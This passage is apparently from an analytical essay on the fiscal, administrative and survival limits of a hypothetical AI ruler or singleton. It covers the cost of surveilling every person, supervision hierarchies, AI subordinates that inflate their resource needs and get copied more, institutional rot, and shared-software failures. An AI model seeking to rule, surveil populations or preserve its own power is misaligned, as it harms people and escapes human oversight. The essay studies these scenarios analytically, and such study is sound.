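An AI ruler could suffer fiscal strain even if it paid no salaries, because it would need energy, computing and the means to enforce its orders. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers account for 60 per cent of the total cost of ownership. They wear out and become obsolete, so even a ruler that did not age would have to keep replacing them.

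If the ruler had rivals, their spending would largely determine how much it needed to spend on computing and weapons. A ruler without rivals could settle for older machines and slower growth. It could also look for energy beyond the Earth, which, as Davidson notes, receives less than a billionth of the sun's output.

The price of computing also determines how closely a ruler could watch its subjects. At the $10 an hour that Finnveden and colleagues estimated for 2022, assigning an AI to watch each of 8 billion people around the clock would cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times world output. At one cent an hour, it would cost $700 billion, less than 1 per cent of world output. The number of available AI systems would also limit surveillance. Stewart cites an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models, or about one for every four people.

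Control becomes unaffordable only if its cost keeps rising faster than output. If control takes 5 per cent of output at first and its cost grows one percentage point a year faster than the economy, it will absorb all output after about 300 years (ln 20 / 0.01). If the difference is three points, this takes about 100 years. If the cost grows more slowly than the economy, control becomes easier to afford, however large the state gets.

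Roman and colleagues compare the burden of running an empire to a predator that keeps growing even as its prey disappears. Their equations include no way for a ruler to reduce this burden, though a capable ruler could presumably close offices it no longer needed.

Supervision need not grow faster than output. If one checker can oversee ten subordinates, and one senior checker can oversee ten checkers, all the checkers together add about one-ninth to the workforce (1/10 + 1/100 + …), whether the state has a thousand subordinates or a billion. This fraction would rise if larger states needed disproportionately more coordination, or if better weapons allowed a single rebel to do more damage. An AI ruler could reduce the need for coordination by organising its government well. The danger from weapons would be harder to avoid, because the technical progress that raises output can also make weapons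 cheaper.

### Ambition without families

Elite overproduction could still occur among an AI ruler's human subjects, because they could raise children to expect high office. If AI systems held every office, all of these people would be disappointed. But if AI also supplied the soldiers and did most of the work, they would be less dangerous than China's failed examination candidates, because they could not win over an army or call an effective strike. A human who ruled through AI would still have relatives and courtiers who wanted a share of power.

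Subordinate AI systems have no families, and a ruler could create exactly as many as it had posts to fill. It could also design them not to want promotion. They might still compete for computing power, because almost any of them could do its job better with more. The system that managed flood defences could have a good case for using the tax office's machines even if it had no political ambition.

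Selection among copies could produce something closer to ambition. Suppose 1 per cent of the ruler's administrators tend to exaggerate their needs, and the extra resources they get improve their results. If the ruler therefore copies them 5 per cent more often than the others in each round of appointments, they will make up half of all administrators after about 94 rounds (ln 99 / ln 1.05). Regular resets would prevent this but would also erase some useful experience.

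An AI ruler that designed its subordinates would therefore avoid most of what Goldstone and Turchin mean by elite overproduction. It would still face competition for resources, which can divide a government even when nobody is born into an elite.

### Would a world government rot?

An AI ruler might find its government harder to run as the centuries passed, even with loyal subordinates and plenty of energy. Robin Hanson uses *rot* to mean the tendency of some large systems to become more tangled, harder to change and less effective over time. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he contrasts such systems with ones that keep improving, such as life on Earth as a whole or an industry with many competing firms.

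Hanson's clearest example is software. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, their haphazard changes connect parts that used to be separate. Each later change then affects more of the program and takes more work, so people change it less. Restructuring the code can make it more flexible for a while, but programmers almost always end up replacing a large program with one written from scratch. Laws become tangled in a similar way, and Justinian had to have the Roman legal code simplified. Hanson argues that firms and empires decline too, but others take their place. A world government would have no competitor to replace it.

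Hanson's evidence is stronger for some of these systems than for others. Older firms tend to grow more slowly, but he acknowledges that their risk of dying doesn't seem to depend on their age. For empires, he relies partly on Scheffer and colleagues' study of ageing states, whose results could be partly due to missing records of short-lived states.

A simple calculation shows why tangled systems are so expensive to change. Suppose a change to one part forces changes to *m* other parts on average, and each of those forces *m* more. If *m* is less than 1, the total number of changes is:

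1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

When *m* is 0.5, one intended change requires two changes in all. It requires 10 when *m* is 0.9 and 100 when *m* is 0.99, and the expected number has no limit if *m* reaches 1. If an AI ruler could make each change with a tenth of the effort a human ruler needs, that would offset a rise in *m* from 0 to 0.9. If *m* then rose to 0.99, each intended change would take ten times as much effort again. Greater ability would therefore only postpone the problem unless the ruler also used it to keep *m* low.

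An AI ruler might be able to prevent or repair rot in its laws and code if that rot comes mainly from limited human attention. Programmers and legislators often add a quick fix because they have no time to understand everything their predecessors wrote. A ruler that could read all its laws and code before every change could avoid many of the tangles these fixes create and keep clearing up the rest.

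However, some connections are useful, and removing them would lose their benefits. Regions that share a power grid need fewer spare power stations, but a fault in one region can black out the others. Good design can limit the number of connections. Among 1,000 offices there are 499,500 possible pairs. If the ruler groups them into 100 departments of ten, and departments deal with one another only as whole units, 9,450 pairs remain. The ruler would still lose whatever offices in different departments had gained by dealing with one another directly. If useful connections multiply faster than output as a state grows, even a very able ruler would have to manage more connections per unit of output or give up the benefits of some.

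A singleton could try to replace outside competition by letting its provinces govern themselves in different ways and copying the most successful. The more independence it gave them, the more they would learn, but a successful province might also become a rival. An AI ruler that already had rivals would have a strong reason to reform, because one of them might conquer it if it didn't. A singleton's government could become less effective for centuries with no one able to replace it.

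Hanson leaves the matter open, and asks whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would be enough. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries about a world government that works too well. He argues that futarchy, his proposed system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets help choose policies, could govern better and so reduce the disadvantages that limit the size of organisations today. A world government of this kind with the goal of preserving itself might be very good at preventing rivals, even while humanity slowly died out. An AI ruler might be competent enough to overcome some of the disadvantages of size without futarchy.

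### Disasters and shared failures

Drought and plague would affect an AI ruler mainly through its human subjects, if it cared about them or needed their work. Its copies would be scattered, so a local disaster would not destroy them all. If ten sites each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all ten that year would be 1 in 10²⁰.

Extra sites don't protect the ruler against a failure that affects every copy, such as a flaw in their shared software. If such a failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the ruler's hazard would be almost exactly 1 in 10,000, however many sites it had. It would then have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years but almost no chance of lasting a million. The ruler could run different software at different sites to make a shared failure less likely, but the copies might then be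 more likely to disagree.

Distant copies of the ruler could also depend on the same few chip factories. If servers lasted five years and an earthquake or war stopped chip production, the ruler would lose a fifth of its original computing capacity every year. It could stockpile chips, as Chinese dynasties stored grain, or build factories in several regions.

A ruler with rivals would have to recover from a disaster before the rivals could take advantage of it. A singleton could take longer, but if it failed completely, no other government would be left to restore order. Hanson lists this risk among the drawbacks of any global government, which he calls "a single point of failure for the globe".
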